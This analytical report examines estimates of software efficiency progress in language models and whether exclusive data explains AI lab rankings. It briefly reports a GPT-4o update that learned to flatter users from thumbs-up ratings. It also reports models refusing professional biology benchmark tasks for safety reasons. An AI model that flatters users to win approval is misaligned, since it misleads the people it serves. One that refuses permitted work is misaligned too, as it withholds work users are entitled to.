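Their results for mathematics suggest that targeted training matters. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, shared progress was worth a factor of 11 instead of 7.5, and the gap between a developer's more and less efficient models was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. The team suggests that some developers may have worked specifically on mathematics. Those developers could have used better problems, better training methods or both, as the controlled experiments on text and recipes would suggest.

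### Estimates of yearly software progress

Other researchers have ignored the differences between developers and estimated how quickly the whole field becomes more efficient. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used 231 models from 2012 to 2023, scored by their loss on three standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token becomes more effective at a steady rate. After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, they estimated that the compute needed for a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the corresponding range of 2 to 6 times a year.

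Unlike the regression on 809 models, this one separates the number of tokens from the number of parameters. It attributes 57% of the improvement between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3 to more parameters, 36% to more tokens and 7% to using either more efficiently. So more text was a large part of what people later called scale. But better text would count as efficiency here, so this study doesn't isolate data quality.

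Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the formula assumes every lab has the same software on any given date. Labs differ, and they choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. If labs with better methods also use more data, the regression attributes some of the improvement from methods to data and underestimates software progress. If they use less data because they can win with less, the regression overestimates software progress.

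The bias could be large. In this kind of formula, the growth rate of data efficiency is the coefficient for the effect of the year divided by the coefficient for the effect of data. Experiments that hold the methods fixed put the data coefficient at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. Dividing by a coefficient nine times too small overstates the growth rate by a factor of about nine. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, a gain of 2.7 times a year would shrink to about 12% a year.

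Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two coefficients could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the range of model sizes in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when better methods coincided with more data and 93% when they coincided with less.

The regression on 809 models avoids part of this problem because its developer terms account for lasting differences between labs, but not for choices within a lab. If a company tests several recipes and uses the best one for its largest training run, the regression will attribute some of that recipe's benefit to compute.

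*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes a different approach and estimates the benefit of compute from models that share a recipe. Its formula is:

capability = k ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the software. Within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, the recipe stayed the same while compute varied, so the slope for each generation gives an estimate of k. The average was 0.168 on the paper's original capability scale. Among frontier models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This result is very sensitive to k, and so to the choice of Llama models. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20.

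*The Price of Progress* (2025) offers another measure of efficiency by tracking the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. It considers only open models, to limit the effects of competition on prices, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. It finds a remaining gain of about 3 times a year. For the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that this is close to the 2024 estimate and to a 2025 guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the price figure is about running models and the 2024 estimate is about training them.

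In February 2026 Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, revised the estimate upward in Epoch AI's newsletter. Ho accepted that Whitfill's objection might be devastating for the earlier figure, but several methods had pointed to gains of several times a year, and the older estimates mostly missed improvements in post-training. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. As a check, Ho compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with the same compute. The newer model's higher MMLU score implies a gain of only 2 to 5 times a year.

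Ho also finds an efficiency gain of 10 times a year hard to reconcile with how little network designs have changed. DeepSeek V3 came almost six years after GPT-2, so that rate implies a nearly million-fold gain between two recognisably similar designs. To explain this, Ho argues that better data supplied much of the gain and that some improvements become more valuable with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer.

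Scale-dependent improvements also complicate the labs' own yearly figures. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the old recipe would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the efficiency gain is about 3 times. If the lab used the new recipe to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the old recipe might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that rumours of gains of 10 times a year at AI companies come from the first kind of comparison, made at the new model's larger compute budget.

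*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that causation could run both ways. Developers may have found mostly methods that work best at large scale because they were planning larger runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs.

Whether compute or software appears to have contributed more depends on the estimate of software progress. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If software improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold, and compute accounts for about 59% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If software improves tenfold a year, effective compute grows 50-fold, and compute accounts for about 41%. Both rates of software progress are within the current range of uncertainty.

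### Catching up to a fixed level

Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly developers can reduce the compute needed to repeat an achievement. In a post, Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher drew a trend line through the compute of successive models that each reached it with less compute than any before. Compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

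| Estimate | What had to stay equal | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | About 3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability score, distilled models removed | 6 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score, measured by the cost of running open models | About 3 |
| Ho's 2026 judgement for Epoch AI | Capability, with post-training included | 10 |
| Scher | Benchmark level that another model had already reached | 16 to 60 |

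Scher's individual lines showed yearly gains ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold. Some are based on two or three models, and one inefficient early model can make a line much steeper. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the result, because both had used a lot of compute for their scores. Scher removed them and still got a median gain of 16 times a year and an average of 44. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, since newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks and use more compute while answering. Scher's overall estimate for catching up is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

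A comparison of two Alibaba models makes the rate more believable. Training Qwen2.5-72B took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored it with around a tenth of the training compute, but the smaller model writes many more tokens per answer and costs more to run.

Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier. A follower knows that the goal is reachable, can read whatever the leader published and can train on the leader's outputs. Scher kept distilled models in the data, reasoning that later developers will always have earlier models to learn from. That is reasonable for predicting how soon a capability will spread, but it makes the figure a poor guide to the efficiency of the leading labs, which have no stronger public model to copy.

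### Magic's fifty-fold claim

The coding startup Magic reports a more recent example of a large efficiency gain in its own models. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. Magic's run took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, around half of GPT-3's total, and cost about $0.5 million. A run ten times larger then reached a lower loss than any open base model Magic tested.

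Magic measured loss in bits per byte rather than per token. The tests included private code, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to unpublished mathematics problems. For each test, Magic fitted a curve to its own runs and used it to estimate how much compute its recipe would need to match DeepSeek's loss. The estimates were 48 times lower than DeepSeek's compute for code, 45 times lower for research papers and 127 times lower for the mathematics solutions.

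Magic attributes its efficiency gains to tens of changes to the design, optimiser, training objective and choice of data. It tested each change on three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute, and kept those whose trend suggested they would help at larger scale. Together, the changes made its training recipe about 500 times as efficient as the one it used in late 2024, which was much less efficient than DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

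Magic does not isolate the contribution of data, but its results by subject suggest that data mattered. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, the saving was 120-fold on computer science papers, 48-fold on engineering papers and 21-fold on mathematics papers. A better network design should help with all three subjects, and it is hard to see why it would help nearly six times as much with computer science as with mathematics. A training mixture weighted towards computing would explain the pattern more easily. Magic wants to build models for coding and AI research, and says it gave low priority to subjects such as local news and sport.

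Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison, because Magic had not released its model when it published the results. An outside company, Fireworks, checked the open models' scores but not Magic's own. Magic estimates that two newer models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark, are 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Magic's advantage on private code, which is 31-fold over Kimi K2, would then be 12-fold over Kimi K3 and 9-fold over Muse Spark. Magic had no access to the base models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the result does not show that it is more efficient than those leading developers.

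Similar loss did not mean similar performance either. After a short run of reinforcement learning, the Magic model that had roughly matched DeepSeek's loss solved 31% of a private set of competition mathematics problems, while the finished DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65%. The larger Magic model solved 72%, and GPT-6 Astra solved every problem. Magic presumes that the other companies used orders of magnitude more compute for reinforcement learning. If so, Magic's efficient pretraining made up for much of DeepSeek's advantage in compute but was not enough to match OpenAI.

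## What data one lab has that others lack

Data can explain why one lab outranks another only if the better lab has useful material that its rivals cannot get. Training data ranges from web pages that anyone can download to recordings of a lab's own researchers at work. Outsiders can often find out which labs hold a kind of data, but rarely how much a model learned from it, because labs publish so little about their training data.

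### How little labs disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by Stanford researchers, scores companies on how much they reveal about their large general-purpose models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions about how companies acquire data and use customers' records, and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But companies have scored poorly on data in every edition, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls the industry "systemically opaque" about training data. Meta, for example, published no technical report for Llama 4.

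Anthropic ranked second in 2025 among the six companies that Stanford has scored every year, yet it also reveals little about its data. The newsletter issue *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* notes that Anthropic did not disclose what it trained Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on. Its 2025 system card for Claude 4 listed the main kinds of data, but not the amounts: public web text, non-public material from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and data Anthropic generated itself.

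The table is ordered roughly from the most widely shared data to the most exclusive. The last column is inference, since labs almost never publish what a particular data source added to a model.

| Kind of data | Who has it | Known use in training | What it could plausibly improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Every lab | Yes | General knowledge and language |
| Licensed archives | Labs that pay, often several at once | Yes, in some deals | Recent facts, everyday advice |
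| Scanned books | Google, Anthropic | Yes at Anthropic, undisclosed at Google | Specialist knowledge, long-form writing |
| Platform data | Google (YouTube), xAI (X), Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | Yes, in unknown amounts | Video, speech, images, current events |
| Commissioned expert work | The lab that pays for it | Yes | Law, medicine, finance |
| RL environments | Labs that build or buy them | Yes | Coding, office work, using software |
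| Conversations and coding sessions | The company that runs the product | Yes, where its terms allow | Understanding vague requests, long coding tasks |
| Records of a lab's own research | That lab | Partly reported | AI research |

### Archives, books and platforms

Licensing deals seldom give a lab data that no rival has. Reddit's 2024 IPO filing disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. Reddit licensed its posts to Google and then to OpenAI, so neither has exclusive access. OpenAI's five-year agreement with the newspaper publisher News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million. Other labs may still have copies of News Corp's older articles from the web, in which case OpenAI mainly gained newer articles and legal certainty.

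Books hold more text than most archives, and Google had scanned more than 40 million of them by 2019. In 2025 Harvard released nearly a million public-domain volumes that Google had scanned from its library, which came to 242 billion tokens. If Google's other scans are about as long, 40 million books would hold roughly 10 trillion tokens, two-thirds of what Meta used to train Llama 3. Google has not disclosed whether it trains its Gemini models on these scans, and many of the books are still under copyright.

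According to a June 2025 court ruling, Anthropic built its own library by buying millions of printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages, then trained on part of it. A rival with enough money could do the same, so Anthropic's advantage from the scans would last only until others copied the idea.

Platforms are harder to copy because the owner controls access. In 2025 Google confirmed that it trains Gemini and its video generator, Veo, on some YouTube videos. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had also transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube video, about 0.04% of the video on the site. At 150 words a minute, those transcripts would come to about 12 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of Llama 3's training text, so they would be a modest addition to a text model. Google's access to the pictures and sound probably matters more, especially for models that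 generate video or have to understand physical tasks.

X's policies let xAI train on public posts, and in June 2025 X changed its developer terms to forbid anyone else from using its content to train foundation models. Posts on X cover news within minutes, which could help a model with current events. They seem less likely to help much with software engineering or mathematics.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in early 2024 that Facebook and Instagram held hundreds of billions of public images and tens of billions of public videos. He said Meta estimated that this was more data than the Common Crawl web archive. Meta trains on public posts by adults and says it does not use private messages between friends. The volume of this data is a poor guide to its value, because holiday photos and short comments contain few worked solutions to difficult problems.

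### Expert work and environments made to order

Much of the material labs now want has never been on the web. Code is the exception, since GitHub has a lot of it. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, writes that data becomes more private as labs move into accounting, law and healthcare. If so, exclusive data should matter more in these fields than it did in programming.

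Banks, consultancies and law firms have little reason to share their files with AI labs. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, which recruits experts for the labs. He said Goldman Sachs "doesn't love the idea" of models that could automate its business (Zeff 2025, *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*). Labs therefore hire former bankers, consultants and lawyers through Mercor. A former banker cannot lawfully hand over a bank's confidential documents, but can write a realistic valuation exercise and a marking scheme for it.

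Good experts are expensive. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour for such work in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). That is well above the usual rate. At Labelbox, which supplies specialists to OpenAI and others, about 20% of contractors earned more than $90 an hour and nearly 10% earned more than $120, according to company figures in an earlier ForkLog report.

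RL environments turn this kind of expertise into tasks that a program can grade. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at labs and environment companies for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe an environment that copies a Bloomberg terminal, which traders use to look up financial data. A task might be to find the five-year growth rates of several companies, and the grader checks the figures. Startups and older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing sell environments. Labs also build their own, which avoids the supplier's profit margin and keeps their training priorities secret.

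Labs differ in how they buy data. The Information reports that Anthropic has tried many startups, and that individual teams or researchers often strike their own contracts, while OpenAI buys through a central data team. Labs also partner with software companies. For example, Anthropic works with Benchling on biology, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Barber and Denain think it likely that such partners often help create environments or tasks, but the details are not public. Benchling knows how biologists use its software, which a rival lab would struggle to reconstruct from outside.

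Some of a lab's most exclusive data comes from its own researchers' work. Drew reports in *Researchers Record Their Work So AI Can Do Their Jobs* that some AI researchers record how they work so that models can learn to do it. A model would need a lab's failed experiments, internal code and discussions of what to try next to learn AI research, and no supplier sells them. Outsiders don't know how widely labs train on such records.

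### The usage-data loop

People who expect one lab to pull away from the others often point to its users. The argument describes a loop:

1. People bring real tasks to a lab's product, many of which its staff would not have thought of.
2. The product records what each person asked, what the model did and sometimes whether it worked. In a coding session, for example, the user may keep the code, rewrite it or complain.
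3. The lab looks for common failures and turns them into training examples or graded tasks.
4. The next model fails less often, attracts more users and so produces more records.

More users should help most with rare failures. If a model makes a mistake once in 100,000 sessions, a lab with 10 million sessions has about 100 examples, while a lab with 1 million has about 10. For a mistake that occurs once in 100 sessions, the labs have 100,000 and 10,000 examples, and both have plenty. Labs fix common problems first, so the advantage shrinks unless the remaining rare ones matter a great deal to customers.

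A record of a failure also doesn't contain the right answer. If a user gives up on a legal question after three attempts, the lab learns that its model is weak there, but it may still have to pay a lawyer to write a good response.

### What the terms allow

Labs cannot train on everything they record. Their published policies, as they stood in late 2025, treat consumers and businesses very differently:

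| Company | Consumer conversations | Business and developer services |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed unless the user opts out | Not by default |
| Anthropic | Allowed if the user leaves the training setting on, including coding sessions | Not by default |
| Google | Allowed while the user lets Gemini save activity | Not for paid services, but allowed for free developer use |
| xAI | Allowed unless the user opts out | Not by default |

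Meta also trains on conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. Until August 2025, Anthropic left consumer chats out of training unless users gave feedback or specific permission. It now asks consumers whether it may train on their chats, with the setting on by default, and keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years instead of 30 days.

These limits weaken the feedback loop between usage and model improvement in professional work, where it might be most valuable. A programmer who uses Claude Code on a personal subscription may contribute training data, but one who uses it under an employer's business contract normally does not. A lab can therefore have far more professional users than its rivals and still be unable to train on most of their work. As of July 2026, there was no public evidence that labs secretly trained their shared models on business customers' data.

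Companies that build products on the labs' models also hold usage records. Barber and Denain give the example of Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool and can turn its users' data into training tasks. Such records are also for sale in China. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of user behaviour, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete work session. The founder of one profitable AI application asked a friend at DeepSeek where models were heading, and the friend suggested selling data instead of making products. So usage data is less exclusive than one would expect from the loop, at least where an app's owner is willing to sell.

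### Evidence that the loop works

Cursor has published one of the clearest examples. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and Cursor retrains it on whether people accept the suggestions. The company illustrated the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

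0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. In September 2025 Cursor reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Real usage improved this product, although whether a user accepts an edit is a much simpler signal than a judgment of an agent's week of work.

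OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, gives broader evidence. OpenAI took requests that customers had typed into its developer service, paid people to write and rank answers, and trained GPT-3 on the results. Human judges preferred InstructGPT to a baseline model 73% of the time, but they preferred versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on two public collections of language tasks to the same baseline less than 30% of the time. Customers' requests evidently differed a lot from the tasks in those collections. The test exaggerates the value of usage data, since InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning and the judges used requests from the same service.

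Feedback from users can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said the ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping this behaviour in check. Users may rate an answer highly because it is pleasant, so a lab with more ratings does not necessarily know more about which answers are right.

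These cases are about using usage records to improve a model. None shows a lab gaining users because of its data and then using those users' records to extend its lead. To test the data's contribution, a lab could train the same model with and without its usage records and compare the two on tasks from people who use a competitor's product. No leading lab appears to have published such an experiment.

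### What labs spend on data and on compute

Data companies' revenue gives a rough idea of what labs spend on human-made data. Surge AI took in more than $1 billion in 2024, ahead of Scale AI's reported $870 million, according to the feature *Feeding the machine*. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts Scale's 2024 revenue higher, at over $1.4 billion. For comparison, Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI alone spent $3 billion on training compute that year and another $1 billion on research compute.

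Mercor has grown fastest. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, report that its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and that about 91% of it came from makers of foundation models. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, adds that June sales were running at $2 billion a year and that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Chinese labs also buy from American suppliers. Forbes estimates that the six largest labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

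The labs' own budgets are less certain. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. But PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast in which training data costs fall from $500 million a year to $200 million. The forecasts may cover different things, since the first explicitly includes environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* gives an investor's estimate of only tens of millions of dollars a year, growing three- to fivefold into 2026.

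| Lab | Reported data budget | Compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $1 billion for experts and environments | About $17 billion, including roughly $9.5 billion for research and development |
| OpenAI, 2026 | No comparable figure | $50 billion planned, including roughly $19 billion for research and development |
| Anthropic | Over $1 billion discussed for environments in a year | $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 |

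OpenAI's totals come from testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, which Epoch AI reports. The research figures come from Barber and Denain. Anthropic's figure comes from its October 2026 stock-market filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This headline figure combines the cost of training with the cost of serving customers.

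On the higher estimates, OpenAI's 2025 data budget was about a tenth of its compute budget for research and development. Anthropic's was around 6% of its total compute spending. If labs divide their money sensibly, these ratios give some indication of how much they expect data and compute to help. Suppose performance grows as C^a × D^b, where C is spending on compute and D is spending on data. A lab gets the most from its budget when an extra dollar spent on either helps equally, which happens when D/C = b/a. A ratio of one to ten would then mean that a 10% increase in data spending helps about a tenth as much as a 10% increase in compute spending.

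That would be a low value for data, but there are good reasons to think the ratio understates it. Public text, users' conversations and staff recordings cost a lab little and may be worth a great deal. Compute used to write synthetic text counts as compute rather than data. Labs may also want more good environments than anyone can make, in which case a small budget doesn't mean they have little use for more. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that finding experts was easier than checking their work, and one founder said the difficulty of making enough tasks of the required quality limited the company's revenue.

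Most environment tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, estimates that a lab uses about $2,400 of compute to train on each one. The task's price is therefore between 8% and 45% of the combined cost. A lab that saves $1,000 by buying a badly designed task may waste more than twice that in compute. According to 硅星人Pro, Chinese model makers have begun to train with and without a purchased dataset to see what it adds, and some have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be poor.

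Some labs pay more to keep material from competitors. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive environment costs about four to five times as much as one the supplier can also sell to others. A supplier with five likely customers would need to charge about five times the price to make up for the lost sales, so the premium doesn't show that exclusivity makes an environment four or five times as useful. But a buyer who pays it could have had the same tasks for much less, and must think that keeping them from rivals is worth the difference. A lab that buys an environment without exclusive rights has an advantage only until the supplier sells it to someone else.

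## Whether data access explains the rankings

A lab can have data that nobody else has and still owe its lead to something else. If exclusive data explains the rankings, three things should be true of a leading lab:

1. It leads by most in the subjects that its exclusive data covers.
2. It stays ahead of a rival that trains with the same amount of compute.
3. It stays ahead on tests it could not have prepared for.

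If a model leads on existing benchmarks but not on new ones, its lead could still come from data. The data would have improved its scores on those particular benchmarks without making it more capable in general.

### Who leads in which subject

In the autumn of 2026 no lab led in everything, and the lead changed within weeks. According to Lee, in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and held the mathematics record, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October Claude Opus 5.5 had matched Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind them. In November Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the trend for reasoning models before Astra.

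*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a newer test of professional knowledge. SemiAnalysis made the test's 206 tasks with 14 data companies. The tasks come from 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law, biology and software engineering. They are so hard that the best model scored only 12% when the test came out on 1 November.

| Subject | Test and date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
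|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | ECI, October 2026 | 169 | 169 | 166 |
| Mathematics | ECI by subject, September 2026 | – | 170 | – |
| Software engineering | ECI by subject, September 2026 | 167 | 164 | – |
| Cybersecurity | ECI by subject, October 2026 | 171 | 171 | – |
| Professional knowledge | GDPx, November 2026 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 10.9% |

On GDPx, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic amounts to about six tasks out of 206, which could easily be chance. Its lead over Google amounts to about 17 tasks, which is harder to explain by chance.

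Rankings in coding depend on who does the testing. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model state-of-the-art in software engineering. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it level with Fable 5.1 as a coding agent, while Lee's figures put Anthropic ahead. Kan and colleagues also found the later GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering.

Some differences between labs have little to do with ability. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did best in biology on GDPx. Kan and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused more of the tasks for safety reasons.

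### How much of the difference is general

Models rank in a similar order on most benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so models that rank high in one subject tend to rank high in others.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to divide up the variation in benchmark scores between models. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the rest as possible, and so on.

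The first component captured about half of the variation. All its weights were positive, and the largest were close together, between 0.19 and 0.30, so a model scores highly on it by being good at most things. The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
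| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual reasoning | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at acting on a computer, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general level would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so the author named the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI. About half of the variation is general, and a small part is specific to Anthropic's models. The remaining components were no larger than random data would produce.

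These proportions understate the differences between leading labs. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 model mostly shows general progress, while comparing two models from the same month shows much more about the labs. In September 2026, Astra led by two points overall but trailed by a larger margin, three points, in software engineering.

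Both gaps are small next to the rate of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so three points amount to about two and a half months of progress. Data could explain which lab is ahead in a given subject while explaining little of the progress all the labs have made.

### Large archives have not decided the rankings

Google, Meta and xAI each control a platform that their rivals cannot freely use, yet the results do not place all three ahead of other labs. This suggests that archives are not the most important factor.

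| Lab | Distinctive data | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Google | YouTube, scanned books | Three points below the top of the ECI in October 2026 |
| Meta | Facebook and Instagram | 54 on Artificial Analysis's coding index in September 2026, when the leaders had 62 |
| xAI | Posts on X | Reached the top of Chatbot Arena in March 2025, but has not led the ECI |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT conversations | Mathematics record in September 2026, first on GDPx in November |
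| Anthropic | Coding sessions, scanned books | First in software engineering in September 2026, ECI record in November |

Anthropic reached first place without owning a social network, a search engine or a video site, and its rivals could also have obtained the books it scanned.

Leads also change too quickly for archives to explain them. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the ECI for about a year, but the second-longest lead, by o1, lasted only a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. Google has owned YouTube since 2006, and such a lasting advantage cannot by itself explain why a lab is first in one season and third in the next. Google's best recent score rose from 157 in early September 2026 to 166 in October, and its archives can hardly have changed in that time. The jump is less dramatic than it looks, because the earlier score came from a model in Google's smaller and cheaper Flash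 line.

An archive might still help with the subjects it covers. If so, Google's models should do best at video, and Claude's weakness on VideoMME fits Anthropic's lack of a video platform. But OpenAI's models, not Google's, were at the opposite end of that component from Claude. The component combines video with mathematics and computer use, so it is weak evidence of which lab leads in video alone.

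Coding looks like a better case for exclusive data, since Anthropic records coding sessions from users who allow it. These sessions may have helped Anthropic extend its strength in agentic work, but they did not create it. The two models with the most "Claudiness" were the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out before Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. At that time, Anthropic also left consumer conversations out of training by default.

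OpenAI's record in mathematics is also hard to explain by access to an archive. Most published mathematics is available to every lab, and a program can check many answers. Privately made problems, better training methods and more reinforcement learning are more likely causes.

### The case for task-specific data

People who favour the data explanation can answer that the expert work and RL environments labs commission matter more than archives. A few thousand realistic software repair jobs with good graders might teach a model more about programming than any archive of posts and pictures. Most of the data that labs commission is secret.

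How much this kind of data can explain depends on how well models generalise. Epoch AI's analysis describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a lab that improves that ability improves on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and models get better at many things at once only because customers want that and developers do the work for each. Benchmark scores would rise together in both worlds, but in the contingent world a lab's ranking in each subject would depend heavily on the data it had collected for that subject.

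According to the analysis, Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Heavy spending on specialised data is stronger evidence, since labs would need it less if training on a few subjects improved all the others. Even so, labs might buy this data and then find that it also helps with other tasks.

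Differences in compute, research focus and product strategy would produce the same pattern. Suppose two labs each have 10,000 training tasks and 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning. Lab A sells mainly to programmers and puts 70% of both into coding and 30% into mathematics, while Lab B reverses the split. Lab A has 7,000 coding tasks to B's 3,000 and uses 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on coding to B's 3 × 10²⁴. A will probably lead in coding and B in mathematics. Someone who sees only the tasks or only the compute will credit whichever one they see, but the labs have equal totals of both, and the difference comes from what each company decided to work on.

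This makes the task-specific version of the explanation hard to test. After the fact, an observer can attribute any strength to secret data, and most strengths probably do depend on it to some extent. To show that data access itself explains a strength, a researcher would need to know that a rival with the same priorities and compute could not have made or bought similar tasks.

### Equal compute

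Outsiders cannot compare the leading labs at equal compute because the labs do not publish enough figures, and the errors in the estimated developer effects are too large to rank the labs. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so its lead is unlikely to come from scale. This is not enough to conclude that the lead comes from data.

xAI is a useful case because it had both an exclusive platform and a great deal of compute for Grok 3. Yet the models that Epoch AI lists as setting ECI records since September 2024 came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At least in xAI's case, an archive and a very large training run were not enough even together.

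*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence, from a small experiment that changed the data while holding the amount of training fixed. The paper studied Chatbot Arena, a website where a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete there.

The site turns votes into scores by giving each model a strength, π, and choosing the strengths that best fit the results:

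probability that A beats B = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

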